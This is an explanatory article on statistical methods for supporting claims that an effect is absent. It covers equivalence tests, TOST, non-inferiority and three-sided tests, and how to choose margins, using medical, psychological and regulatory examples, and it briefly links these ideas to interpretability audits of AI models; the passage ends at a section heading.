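# Statistical methods for supporting claims of absence, in empirical science and in interpretability audits of AI models

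## What a claim of absence says and why a non-significant result does not support it

Scientists mostly use statistics to show that something exists, such as a drug's effect on blood pressure or a difference between two groups of pupils. But they often need to support the opposite conclusion. A hospital may want to know whether a cheaper treatment works as well as an expensive one, and a psychologist who repeats a famous experiment may come to think that the effect does not exist. An absence claim states that an effect, an event or a mechanism is not there. Statisticians have had methods for supporting such claims for decades, but many researchers know only the ordinary significance test, which is designed to detect differences, and they treat a non-significant result as proof that there is no difference.

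### Four things that "no effect" can mean

Taken strictly, "no effect" means an effect of exactly zero. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, point out that no statistical procedure can confirm this, short of measuring the whole population and finding a difference of exactly zero. Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* adds that even with data from every person in the world, the result of any one study would still vary randomly around the true value. The strict claim may also rarely be true, since effects outside of counts are very rarely absolutely zero, according to Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*.

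A more modest claim is that the effect is smaller than some limit. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, describe a school district that tries out a reading app and decides beforehand that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the licences and the teachers' time. (The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average.) The district wants to know whether the gain is below 0.2, not whether it is zero. It can use data to find out, for instance by testing whether every effect outside the limit can be rejected. Themodest claim becomes a bounded absence claim once it includes an error rate and a scope (which pupils, which app, over how long).

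A claim that an event does not occur should be stated as an upper limit on its rate. If none of 300 patients on a new drug has a seizure, the drug may still cause seizures, but probably in no more than about 1 patient in 100, because at that rate 300 patients would all be free of seizures only about 5% of the time. By the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, when an event does not occur in *n* cases, the interval from 0 to 3/*n* is a 95% confidence interval for its rate.

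The last kind of claim is that a system lacks a particular mechanism, for example that a drug does not act through a particular receptor. This is harder to bound because it concerns how the system works, which no single number captures. A zero effect on the outcome does not show that the mechanism is absent, because it may be inactive under the test conditions or a second mechanism may cancel its effect. To make the claim precise, researchers have to quantify something else, such as how much the mechanism could change the outcome or how often the search would have detected it if it were present.

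An interpretability audit examines the internal workings of an AI model, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output, to learn whether the model has a given mechanism, goal or behaviour. Its readers, such as a company deciding whether to release the model, mostly want to hear that something is absent, such as a hidden goal. Auditors who find nothing are in much the same position as a scientist with a non-significant result, and they have to say what their search could have found.

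### The basic vocabulary and two example studies

Two invented studies test the same treatment. The outcome has a standard deviation of 1 in every group, so differences between groups are in units of standard deviations. In both studies, the treated group scores 0.05 higher on average than the untreated group. One study has 100 people in each group and the other has 20.

The usual analysis tests a null hypothesis, which is an assumption about the size of the effect. Nearly always the assumption is that the true effect is zero, although any other size can be tested in the same way (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the analysis were correct. Calculating it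 requires the standard error, which measures how much the difference between two group averages would vary from study to study by chance alone. With a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is the square root of 2/*n*, where *n* is the number of people per group. That gives 0.14 for the larger study and 0.32 for the smaller. A difference of 0.05 is therefore only about a third of a standard error in the larger study and a sixth in the smaller, and chance alone would produce differences at least that large, in either direction, about 72% and 88% of the time. By convention a result is significant when p is 0.05 or less, so neither result is close to significant.

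A test of this kind can give a significant result when the null hypothesis is true, which is a false alarm, or type I error. The 0.05 threshold limits the rate of these errors to 5% when the null hypothesis is true. The test can also miss a real effect, which is a type II error. Power is the probability of detecting a real effect of a stated size. If the true difference were 0.5, the larger study would have had a 94% chance of a significant result and the smaller one 34%. If the true difference were 0.2, the chances would have been 29% and 9%.

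These error rates describe a procedure over many uses, and they hold only if researchers follow the plan the procedure assumes. Patra and Jha simulated studies in which the analyst looked at the data up to 100 times and stopped at the first p below 0.05. When there was no real effect, 37.6% of the studies ended in a false alarm.

A confidence interval shows the test's result for every possible effect size, not only zero. The 95% interval contains the sizes that the test would not reject at the 0.05 level. Across many valid studies, 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect.

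| | Larger study | Smaller study |
|---|---|---|
| People per group | 100 | 20 |
| Observed difference | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Standard error | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| p-value | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 95% confidence interval | -0.23 to 0.33 | -0.59 to 0.69 |

The larger study's interval includes a modest benefit and a modest harm, but an effect of half a standard deviation in either direction lies well outside it. The smaller study's interval runs from a harm of more than half a standard deviation to a benefit of more than two thirds of a standard deviation. Yet the smaller study has the higher p-value. If a high p-value were evidence for the null hypothesis, the smaller study would be the better evidence of absence, even though it rules out almost nothing.

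Even the larger study does not show that the effect is zero. The observed difference of 0.05 is halfway between zero and 0.10, so the data fit a true difference of 0.10 exactly as well as they fit a true difference of zero. Greenland and colleagues point out that whenever p is below 1, some other effect size is more compatible with the data than the null value is. The larger study would not satisfy the school district either, since its interval extends past 0.2. Saying that an interval "rules out" the effects outside it also needs some care. Greenland and colleagues object to calling such effects refuted, because the interval depends on all the assumptions of the analysis and an arbitrary choice of 95%, as well as on the data.

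### Altman and Bland's warning

The best-known statement of the problem in medicine is *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a one-page note by the statisticians Altman and Bland (1995). They objected to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between treatments. The word implies that the trial showed there was no difference, when usually it only failed to show one.

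Their main example is a trial of two treatments for variceal bleeding, which is bleeding from swollen veins. One treatment was the drug octreotide, and the other was sclerotherapy, in which doctors inject the veins to close them. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. With so few, the trial had a 5% chance of reaching significance if the difference that the researchers considered clinically worthwhile existed. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

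That trial was an extreme case, but small trials were common. Altman and Bland cite a survey by Freiman and colleagues of 71 trials with p above 0.1, all published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978 and 1979. Only 30% of these trials had enough patients for 90% power to detect a difference in effectiveness as large as 50% between treatments.

The mistake can also keep patients from getting a treatment that works. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, after heart attacks, only five found a significant effect. Anyone who simply counted significant results would have concluded that the drugs failed. When researchers pooled the trials, mortality was 22% lower with treatment, and the result was highly significant. Altman and Bland attribute a long delay in recognizing streptokinase's benefit to the non-significant trials. Greenland and colleagues calculate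 that even five studies with p = 0.10 each, none of them significant alone, combine to an overall p of 0.01.

Almost a quarter of a century later, Amrhein, Greenland and McShane (2019) were still protesting against the dismissal of possibly crucial effects in *Scientists rise up against statistical significance*, with the support of more than 800 signatories. Halsey estimates that around half of research papers still make this mistake, and some of them bear on policy. *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* describes a laboratory experiment in which Polinski and colleagues tested whether fighting off a virus places measurable metabolic and related burdens on a species of wild salmon. They rejected all three of their hypotheses because of non-significant results, during a dispute over whether one such virus, PRV, threatens wild populations.

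Part of the problem is how researchers word non-significant results. Lakens gives the example of researchers who make volunteers carry heavy boxes to tire them, and who want to be sure that the task doesn't affect their mood. With 15 people per group, the average mood scores differ by 0.32 points with a p-value of 0.42, and the researchers wrongly write that mood did not differ. With the same averages and 200 people per group, p would have been 0.003 and they would have reported an effect. They wanted to say that mood did not differ by an amount that matters, but a test against zero does not address that claim. As Harms and Lakens explain, a non-significant result does not distinguish an effect too small to matter from a study too weak to tell. Halsey argues that the only safe way to report a high p-value is to say, without further interpretation, that there was no statistically significant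 difference.

### When finding nothing is evidence

Taken literally, though, the maxim in Altman and Bland's title is too strong. Someone who looks out of a cabin at snow-covered ground and sees no bear tracks has good reason to think no bear has passed by. The philosopher Christopher Stephens uses this case in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (2011) to argue that absence of evidence usually is evidence of absence. He uses a Bayesian framework, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence comes in.

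The argument takes two steps. Suppose that tracks are more probable if a bear came than if none did; otherwise tracks would not be evidence of bears in the first place. Then a lack of tracks must be more probable if no bear came than if one did, since in each case the probabilities of tracks and of no tracks add up to one. So seeing no tracks has to lower the probability of a bear, unless the observer was already certain. Stephens leaves open by how much. One standard measure is the ratio of two probabilities:

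probability of finding nothing if the thing is absent ÷ probability of finding nothing if the thing is present

The odds of absence after the search are the prior odds multiplied by this likelihood ratio. The ratio's denominator is the probability that the search misses something that is there, which is one minus the detection rate. If a search never gives a false alarm and has a detection rate of 90%, finding nothing multiplies the odds of absence by 10. At a detection rate of 50% the factor is 2, and at 5% it is only 1.05.

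For a significance test, power corresponds to the detection rate in the formula. In the octreotide trial, assuming the usual 0.05 threshold, the chance of a non-significant result was 95% if the treatments did not differ, and also 95% if they differed by a clinically worthwhile amount. The ratio is 1, so the non-significant result gave no information about whether there was a worthwhile difference, which was the question the doctors cared about. Altman and Bland's warning and Stephens's reply lead to the same conclusion about this trial.

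They agree about the two example studies as well. A non-significant result multiplies the odds in favour of a true difference of zero, rather than 0.5, by about 16 in the larger study (0.95 divided by 0.06) and by about 1.4 in the smaller one (0.95 divided by 0.66). When the alternative is a true difference of 0.2, the factor is only about 1.3 even in the larger study. The strength of a null result therefore depends on the size of the effect it is weighed against.

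This calculation uses only whether the result was significant, which can mislead, so the ratio should use the data themselves when they are available. Greenland and colleagues warn that a study with 90% power for some effect can give a non-significant result that fits that effect better than it fits zero. For example, an estimate 1.8 standard errors above zero has a p-value of 0.07 against zero, so it is not significant. The effect for which the study had 90% power lies about 3.2 standard errors above zero, and testing the same estimate against that effect gives a p-value of 0.15. Someone who knew only that the result was non-significant would multiply the odds of absence by more than 9, even though the estimate is closer to the effect than to zero.

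Two of Stephens's conditions also matter outside statistics. First, the observer must have looked. A company that never checked a drug for side effects has no evidence that the drug is free of them. Second, the observer must take into account everything already known about the search. If a friend staying in the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, unmarked snow is just as probable after a bear's visit as without one, so the ratio of the two probabilities is back to 1.

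## Equivalence tests

An ordinary significance test can reject the absence of an effect but not support it, because "no effect" is its null hypothesis. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the effect is at least as large as a stated limit, in one direction or the other. Rejecting it supports the claim that the effect lies between the two limits. Researchers should set these limits, called the equivalence margin, before they see the data, normally at the smallest effect that would matter for the decision or theory at hand.

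For a difference between two averages and a margin of 0.4, the hypotheses are:

- Null hypothesis: the true difference is -0.4 or lower, or it is 0.4 or higher.
- Alternative hypothesis: the true difference is between -0.4 and 0.4.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the researcher claiming absence. A non-significant result means the researcher has failed to rule out an effect large enough to matter, so only fairly precise data can support the claim.

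### From material significance to generic drugs

The idea of testing against a range instead of a single point goes back to Hodges and Lehmann's *Testing the Approximate Validity of Statistical Hypotheses* (1954, reprinted 2012). They separated statistical significance from what they called material significance and modified the standard tests to match. In their version of Student's t-test, the null hypothesis is that two averages differ by no more than a stated amount. Rejecting it shows that the difference is larger than that amount, but a weak study that fails to reject it is as uninformative as in an ordinary test. To support a claim of absence, statisticians still had to make a large difference the null hypothesis.

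A manufacturer that wants to sell a generic copy of a drug has to show that the body absorbs the copy as it absorbs the original. In the usual study, each volunteer takes both products at different times, and researchers measure how much of the drug reaches the blood, for example as the highest concentration or the total exposure over time. Until the 1980s, analysts commonly judged the results by the "power approach". They ran an ordinary test of no difference and, if the result was not significant, estimated the test's power to detect a difference just large enough to matter. If the estimate was at least 80%, they declared the products equivalent.

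Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), criticized this method in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987). He considers a study of 12 people with a margin of 20 units. If the observed difference is 10 units with a standard error of 6, the study passes as equivalent under the power approach. If the standard error is only 2, the same difference fails, because the ordinary test now detects it. The study with more precise data fails even though the difference is well inside the margin.

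The method's rate of wrongly declaring equivalence was also hard to predict. Some users believed it was at most 5%, because they ran the ordinary test at the 0.05 level. Others believed it was 20%, which is one minus the required power. Schuirmann calculated that the maximum is about 6% in a study of 12 people and about 12% with 100 degrees of freedom (roughly 100 people), and that it approaches 20% only as studies grow further. The actual rate in a given study may be lower and cannot be known in advance, because it depends on the unknown variability of the measurements.

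Schuirmann recommended two one-sided tests instead, a procedure now known as TOST. One test is against the lower limit and the other against the upper limit, and the analyst declares equivalence only if both are significant. In the 12-person example, TOST reverses both results. The study with a standard error of 6 narrowly fails, and the one with a standard error of 2 passes easily. If the usual assumptions about the data hold, the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence never exceeds the level of the one-sided tests, whatever the variability.

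Regulators now apply the same logic to a ratio. *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024) covers ordinary tablets and capsules. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common requirements, and the FDA issued it in the United States in October 2024. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' geometric means (averages taken on the logarithmic scale) must lie between 80.00% and 125.00%, in a study with at least 12 people, according to a report on the draft by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. These limits are equally far from "no difference" on the logarithmic scale, because 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.8.

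The whole interval has to fit within the limits, not only the estimate, so the rule does not mean that a generic can deliver 20% less of the drug and still pass. For example, in a study of 24 people where the logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of 0.08, the estimated ratio would have to be between about 92% and 109%.

Psychologists adopted equivalence tests much later, although several writers had tried to introduce them. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, attributes the delay partly to a lack of easy software and of guidance on setting margins. This changed with the replication crisis, when researchers who repeated well-known experiments needed a way to report an informative failure to replicate. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* cites one notable case, a set of experiments published by Daryl Bem in 2011 in which people ostensibly predicted the future.

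### Two t statistics and one interval

A t statistic is the distance between an estimate and a hypothetical value, divided by the standard error. An ordinary test measures the distance from zero. TOST measures the distances from the two limits:

lower test: t = (observed difference + margin) ÷ standard error

upper test: t = (margin - observed difference) ÷ standard error

A large test statistic in the lower test is evidence that the true difference is above the lower limit, and a large one in the upper test is evidence that it is below the upper limit. Each test has its own p-value. Both tests have to be significant, so the result depends on the larger p-value, and researchers usually report only that one.

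Running two tests often requires a stricter threshold, because each test adds a chance of a false alarm, but TOST needs no such correction. Hemerik (2026) argues in *Multiple Testing* that the true difference cannot be both below the lower limit and above the upper limit, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true. A false claim of equivalence requires the analyst to reject the true null hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time.

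A more general reason is that both tests have to succeed. If a researcher ran two independent tests and claimed a discovery when either was significant, the false alarm rate could reach almost 10%. Requiring both to be significant can only make false claims rarer. Statisticians call the stricter combination an intersection-union test and the looser one a union-intersection test. In Berger and Senn (2014), *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn*, Roger Berger, who worked on the theory, corrects readers who had swapped the two names.

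TOST at the 5% level also amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. To prove this, let *d* be the observed difference, *s* its standard error, Δ the margin, and *c* the value that a t statistic must reach for a one-sided p-value of 0.05.

- The lower test is significant when (*d* + Δ)/*s* ≥ *c*, which is the same as *d* - *cs* ≥ -Δ.
- The upper test is significant when (Δ - *d*)/*s* ≥ *c*, which is the same as *d* + *cs* ≤ Δ.

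Because *c* cuts off 5% in each tail of the t distribution, *d* - *cs* and *d* + *cs* are the ends of the 90% interval. Both tests are therefore significant exactly when the whole interval lies within the margin.

Requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie within the equivalence limits tests equivalence at the 5% level, not 10%. If the true difference is exactly at the upper limit, the interval will fall entirely below it 5% of the time and entirely above it 5% of the time. An interval above the limit correctly fails the test, so only the 5% that fall below can produce a false pass. Using a 95% interval would lower the level to 2.5%.

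### The two example studies

The observed difference was 0.05 standard deviations in both example studies, and neither result was close to significant in an ordinary test. With a margin of 0.4, TOST gives different results for the two studies.

| | Larger study | Smaller study |
|---|---|---|
| People per group | 100 | 20 |
| Lower test, against -0.4 | t = 3.18, p < 0.001 | t = 1.42, p = 0.08 |
| Upper test, against 0.4 | t = 2.47, p = 0.007 | t = 1.11, p = 0.14 |
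| 90% confidence interval | -0.18 to 0.28 | -0.48 to 0.58 |
| Conclusion | Any difference is smaller than 0.4 | Nothing shown |

The larger study supports a bounded absence claim because its 90% interval lies well inside the margin and the deciding p-value is 0.007. The smaller study, with a p-value of 0.14, does not support such a claim.

The smaller study could not have passed the test, whatever its result. Its interval extends 0.53 on either side of the estimate, so even an observed difference of zero would have left both ends outside the margin. Schuirmann thought a test should work this way, with no chance of concluding equivalence from an inadequate study.

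In imprecise studies, TOST wrongly declares equivalence much less often than its nominal 5%, and it can miss equivalence that exists. Hauck and Anderson had proposed a more powerful procedure, whose p-value is approximately the difference between the two one-sided p-values. Schuirmann objected with the example of a hypothetical study whose one-sided p-values are 0.44 and 0.40. The study comes nowhere near excluding either limit, but the difference is 0.04, so it counts as showing equivalence. The smaller example study would get 0.06 by this rule, just above the 0.05 threshold, although it cannot exclude a difference of half a standard deviation. Schuirmann conceded that Hauck and Anderson's procedure had advantages for moderately imprecise studies, and he suggested that the best method might be a compromise.

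### Combining an equivalence test with an ordinary one

A researcher can run both kinds of test on the same data. Lakens sets out the four possible results:

| Ordinary test against zero | Equivalence test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Not significant | Significant | Any effect is smaller than the margin |
| Significant | Significant | There is an effect, but it is smaller than the margin |
| Significant | Not significant | There is an effect, which may or may not be large enough to matter |
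| Not significant | Not significant | Inconclusive |

The larger example study belongs in the top row and the smaller one in the bottom row. Lakens gives a real example of the top row. In an experiment with 21 people per group, people exposed to organic food made harsher moral judgments than a control group. In a replication with 184 people, the two groups averaged 5.22 and 5.25 on a seven-point scale. With a margin of 0.384 points, the equivalence test gave p = 0.004, so the replicators could reject effects that large instead of reporting only a nonsignificant result.

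Differences that are statistically significant but negligible are common in large samples, where even tiny differences are detectable. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* supposes that the researchers who made volunteers carry heavy boxes regard any mood difference under half a point as too small to matter. With 200 people per group, their difference of 0.32 points would be significant, but the 90% interval would run from -0.498 to -0.142, just inside the margin, and the equivalence test would give p = 0.048. They could then conclude that the boxes affected mood, but by too little to matter. With 15 people per group and the same averages, the interval would run from -0.99 to 0.35 and the study would be inconclusive.

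### Testing whether an effect is large enough to matter

The third row of the table describes an effect that is not zero and that the equivalence test did not show to be small. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, warn against treating such a result as evidence of an important effect. They imagine a company that tries a sales tactic in some of its branches and regards any change below $10,000 in a branch's monthly sales as unimportant. If sales fall by $7,500, with a standard error of $3,000, the fall is significantly different from zero, and the 90% interval, from about -$12,400 to -$2,600, extends past the margin. The loss may be important, but the best estimate of it, $7,500, is in the range the company regards as unimportant.

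Researchers need a minimum-effect test to show that an effect is large enough to matter. Its null hypothesis is that the effect is no larger than the margin, as in Hodges and Lehmann's version of the t-test. The test rejects this hypothesis only if the confidence interval lies entirely beyond the margin. Minimum-effect tests are especially useful for large observational datasets, where almost all variables are slightly correlated and rejecting an effect of exactly zero means little. For this reason, some psychologists have proposed testing correlations against 0.1 instead of zero.

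Three-sided testing combines a minimum-effect test in each direction with an equivalence test. Goeman, Solari and Stijnen introduced it in medical statistics in 2010, and Isager and Fitzgerald recommend it as a default whenever researchers can name a smallest effect that matters. With an overall error rate of 5%, the rules are:

- If the 95% interval lies entirely below the lower limit, the effect is negative and large enough to matter.
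- If the 90% interval lies entirely between the limits, the effect is negligible.
- If the 95% interval lies entirely above the upper limit, the effect is positive and large enough to matter.
- Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

The intervals have different widths because the possible mistakes differ. When the true effect is negligible, the analyst can wrongly call it importantly positive or importantly negative, so each of these claims gets half of the 5% error rate. When the true effect is above the upper limit, the analyst can wrongly call it negligible or importantly negative. Both mistakes require an estimate far below the upper limit, so together they have a probability of at most 5%. The equivalence test therefore keeps its full 5%, and researchers who already use TOST can add the other two tests without losing power to show equivalence.

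In the sales example, with the same standard error of $3,000, a gain of $18,000 would count as important and a gain of $4,500 as negligible. A loss of $15,500 would be inconclusive. The estimate is well past the margin, but the 95% interval extends to about -$9,600, which is inside it. The company would need more data before banning the tactic.

### Testing in one direction only

Often only one direction matters. A hospital considering a cheaper treatment wants to know that it is not noticeably worse than the expensive one, and does not mind if it is better. The hospital needs a non-inferiority test, which is the lower of the two tests in TOST when higher scores are better. The null hypothesis is that the new treatment is worse by at least the margin. Rejecting it does not show that the new treatment is just as good, because it may still be worse by less than the margin.

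If the example studies compared a cheap treatment with an expensive one, and the cheap one scored 0.05 higher, only the test against -0.4 would matter. The larger study would pass it (p < 0.001), and the smaller one would fail (p = 0.08), though by less than in the two-sided version.

The school district, by contrast, needs only the upper test to reject the reading app, because it would also reject an app that made pupils worse. This test checks whether the app's effect is below the district's limit of 0.2. The larger study fails it, with a p-value of 0.15. The same data can support one claim of absence but not another, so a report of an equivalence test is close to meaningless unless it states the margin.

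### Comparing whole distributions

All of these tests compare averages, but two groups can have the same average and still differ in important ways, for example if a treatment helps half of the patients and harms the other half equally. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) extends the method to whole distributions by replacing the difference between averages with a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For two samples, this measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest gap between the groups in the average of any function from a large family of functions of the data. With a suitable family, the true discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are identical. As in other equivalence tests, the null hypothesis is that the discrepancy is at least as large as the margin.

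It is difficult to decide how small the observed discrepancy must be to support a claim of equivalence. One method approximates the discrepancy's random variation with a normal distribution, which gives high power but can produce too many false claims of equivalence when the sample or the margin is small. Liu and Gandy instead use a bootstrap, which estimates the variation by repeatedly resampling the data. In their experiments, it controlled the rate of false claims even in small samples but had less power. Margins are also harder to interpret for this kind of discrepancy than for averages, because it has no everyday unit such as points on a test.

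### What a significant equivalence test supports

A significant equivalence test rejects effects at or beyond the margin, but it leaves every smaller effect possible and so never shows that an effect is exactly zero. The larger example study passes even though a true difference of 0.2 fits its data reasonably well. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* therefore advises against writing "no effect" or calling two groups "similar". It recommends naming the margin and stating that researchers can act as if any effect is smaller, with a given error rate. For the larger study, researchers could write, "We rejected differences of 0.4 standard deviations or more in either direction, at an error rate of 5%."

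The 5% error rate holds only if the researchers chose the margin in advance. If they choose it afterwards, they can make almost any study show equivalence by picking a wide enough margin. The smaller example study, for instance, would show equivalence with a margin of 0.6.

A failed equivalence test also does not show that two things differ. Schuirmann notes that a later study of the same products could still show that they are equivalent.

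An equivalence result applies only to the comparison that the researchers made. Bioequivalence studies of the kind that Schuirmann analysed compare average absorption, so they do not guarantee that each patient absorbs the two products equally well. Two generics can each pass against the original drug without being equivalent to each other. If one truly delivers 82% as much as the original and the other 122%, both are within the limits, but the weaker one delivers only about two thirds as much as the stronger. Likewise, a result for positive mood doesn't establish equivalence for negative mood, and a result from one population may not hold in another.

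The measurement must also be able to detect the effect. If volunteers filled in a mood questionnaire at random, the group averages would be nearly equal, and with enough people the equivalence test would be significant whatever the boxes did to their mood. Researchers couldn't detect this problem from the t statistics or the interval. They can guard against it with a positive control, a case where they know the effect is present. For example, they might give the questionnaire to people whose mood they have deliberately lowered and check that the scores fall.

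## Choosing the smallest effect that matters

The usefulness of a claim that an effect is smaller than some limit depends on how well the limit is chosen. Simonsohn (2015), in *Accepting the Null*, describes accepting a null hypothesis as drawing a line close to zero and then checking that the effect lies below it. An equivalence test performs this check, but researchers must first decide where to draw the line. The larger example study passes with a line at 0.4 standard deviations but not at 0.2, and its data provide no basis for choosing between them.

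A trial that meets its own target can still be unconvincing if its margin was badly chosen. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2021) discusses two trials that compared ximelagatran, a new drug against blood clots, with the standard drug warfarin in patients with an irregular heartbeat. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and similar events. Ximelagatran passed the test in both trials, and commentators hailed a major breakthrough. An FDA advisory committee then judged the margin too generous and also raised concerns about liver damage, and the FDA refused to approve the drug.

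### Patients, costs and theories

In medicine the limit is often the smallest change that patients notice and care about, known as the minimally important difference. To estimate it, researchers can have patients fill in a symptom questionnaire before and after treatment and ask whether they feel the same, slightly better or much better. The average change in score among those who feel slightly better becomes the limit. In one of Campbell and Gustafson's cases, Chang and colleagues compared three days of steroids with five in children with asthma attacks, and used 0.20 points on a symptom score as the minimally important difference.

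Patients may misremember how they felt before, and they differ in how much change they notice. The limit also describes a change in one person, while a trial compares group averages. If a treatment improved one child in ten by a full point and did nothing for the others, the averages would differ by only 0.1. That is below the limit of 0.20, even though the children it helped would clearly notice the improvement.

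A cost–benefit limit is the smallest effect that makes something worth its price. Suppose the school district's reading app costs $40 per pupil, and the district already runs a tutoring programme that gains 0.1 standard deviations for every $20. Spending the same $40 on tutoring would gain 0.2, so a smaller gain from the app would not justify buying it. The limit depends on the price. If the seller halves the price, the limit falls to 0.1, and a trial that ruled out gains of 0.2 is no longer enough to show that the app isn't worth buying.

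People with different stakes will also choose different limits. Researchers tested whether Avastin works as well as the far more expensive Lucentis against an eye disease, using a margin of five letters on an eye chart. Campbell and Gustafson recount that some critics called this margin generous before the results were out, while many doctors were already prescribing Avastin because it was cheaper.

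A theory can supply a limit if it predicts how large an effect should be. Suppose a theory holds that poor sleep causes at least half of a one-point difference in mood between nurses on night shifts and nurses on day shifts. Giving the night nurses normal sleep should then raise their mood by at least 0.5 points, and a trial that rules out a rise that large counts against the theory. Many theories predict only the direction of an effect, so they are compatible with any effect in that direction, however small. The predicted number also depends on side assumptions. If the treatment restores only half of the lost sleep, the prediction may fall to 0.25 points, and the theory's supporters may think of this only after an unfavorable result.

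### Small telescopes

Researchers who repeat an experiment can base their limit on the original study, a method Simonsohn introduced in *Small telescopes* (2015). Suppose an astronomer reports seeing a planet through a small telescope, and others find nothing with a larger one. A planet too faint for either telescope may still be there, but the first astronomer could hardly have seen it. Similarly, the method tests whether the true effect is large enough that the original researchers had a reasonable chance of detecting it. The limit is usually the effect that the original study had 33% power to detect.

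Suppose a team with 20 people per group had published a significant effect, and the two example studies were attempts to replicate it, neither of which found a significant effect. The original study had 33% power to detect a true difference of about 0.49 standard deviations. For the larger replication, a one-sided test against 0.49 would give p = 0.001, so the replicators could say that any effect is too small for the first team to have detected reliably. For the smaller replication, the same test would give p = 0.09, which is too weak to support that conclusion.

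*Performing Small-Telescopes Analysis by Resampling* requires a successful replication to find an effect that is both significant and large enough for the original study to have detected.

The method's weakness is that its limit depends on the size of the original study and a conventional figure of 33%, not on the importance of the effect. If the original study had 10 people per group, the limit would be about 0.7, and the replicators could dismiss an effect of 0.5 that many patients would welcome. With 100 per group, the limit would be about 0.22, and the replicators would need about 265 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out an effect that large when the true effect is zero.

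### Conventional benchmarks

When nothing better is available, researchers often use a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen labelled a "small" effect. Campbell and Gustafson recommend this for outcomes without a meaningful unit, such as scores on a depression scale, where few people could say how many points are negligible. They also suggest that journals adopt default margins, because researchers who want to publish are not in the best position to set their own.

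A benchmark in standard deviations depends on who takes part in the study. A treatment that lowers depression scores by 2 points has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations if the scores have a standard deviation of 10, but 0.4 if the researchers recruit only people with similar symptoms and the standard deviation is 5. The label "small" also doesn't reflect an effect's consequences. An effect well below 0.2 can matter a lot if the outcome is death, or if a cheap treatment reaches millions of people.

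### Is the choice arbitrary?

All these methods leave room for judgement, so a critic can object that a verdict of "negligible" is only the researcher's opinion. Tan (2026), in *Two Kinds of Nothing*, a note on research in finance, replies that the usual practice also sets a limit, but without stating it. A researcher who reads a non-significant result as "no effect" treats every effect inside the confidence interval as unimportant, so the limit is wherever the interval ends. This limit becomes more lenient as the study gets worse, which nobody would choose deliberately. It would be 0.33 standard deviations in the larger example study and 0.69 in the smaller one.

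Tan calls a null result "bounded" if the interval excludes every effect large enough to matter and "vacuous" if it does not. Readers can tell which it is from the estimate, its standard error and the smallest effect that matters. Tan wants authors to state this limit before the results and give a source for it. The limit should be in the units of the decision and refer to a specific change in the explanatory variable. Tan admits that for sixteen years he had read the non-significant results of his own doctoral thesis as showing zero effect.

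The reply shows that the usual practice is no more neutral, but not that any particular limit is right. A stated limit is useful because other people can dispute it.

A stated limit also lets a study rule out a material harm without ruling out a material benefit. In Tan's invented example, a rating with 12 bands is used to explain a company's score between 0 and 1, and a change of 0.02 per band is large enough to matter. The estimated effect of one band is 0.008, with a standard error of 0.013 and a 95% interval from -0.018 to 0.034. The interval excludes a harm of 0.02 per band but not a benefit of 0.02, or even 0.03. The study therefore supports the claim that a higher rating does no material harm, but leaves open whether it does any good.

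Even the finding of no harm depends on measuring the effect per band. Tan describes a rise of three or four bands as large but achievable. Over four bands, the interval includes a fall of 0.072, so a company that cared about a total fall of 0.02 could not rule out harm.

### Choosing the margin after seeing the data

A researcher who sets the margin after seeing the results can always make it wide enough to claim equivalence. Campbell and Gustafson simulated studies with 50 people per group and found that false claims of equivalence became more common the more the margin depended on the data.

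Narrowing a margin after seeing the data can cause problems, just as widening it can. A European drug regulators' committee wrote in 2001 that if the interval for a generic drug's relative absorption runs from 0.90 to 1.15, the company may claim that narrower range instead of the planned 0.80 to 1.25. Campbell and Gustafson worry that researchers would then plan the widest possible margin and shrink it later. They cite a related argument by Ng about a researcher who tests many margins and reports the narrowest one that passes. This doesn't raise the rate of false claims, but a second study of the same size has only about a 50% chance of confirming the finding. The reported margin ends almost exactly where the first study's interval ends, and the second study's interval is as likely to extend past that point as to stop short of it.

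The test requires a margin that is independent of the data, and the surest way to get one is to set it in advance. In a trial of an inhaled insulin, the company had set no non-inferiority margin. An FDA reviewer applied the agency's standard margin for insulins, 0.4 percentage points of HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar), and the 95% interval ended at 0.3. Although the reviewer applied this margin after the trial, it did not depend on the trial's data. The asthma study is harder to judge. The researchers also chose their margin of 0.20 afterwards, and they admitted that it would have been better to set one beforehand. Readers cannot know whether they would have chosen a different number if their interval had ended at 0.25.

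### Equivalence curves

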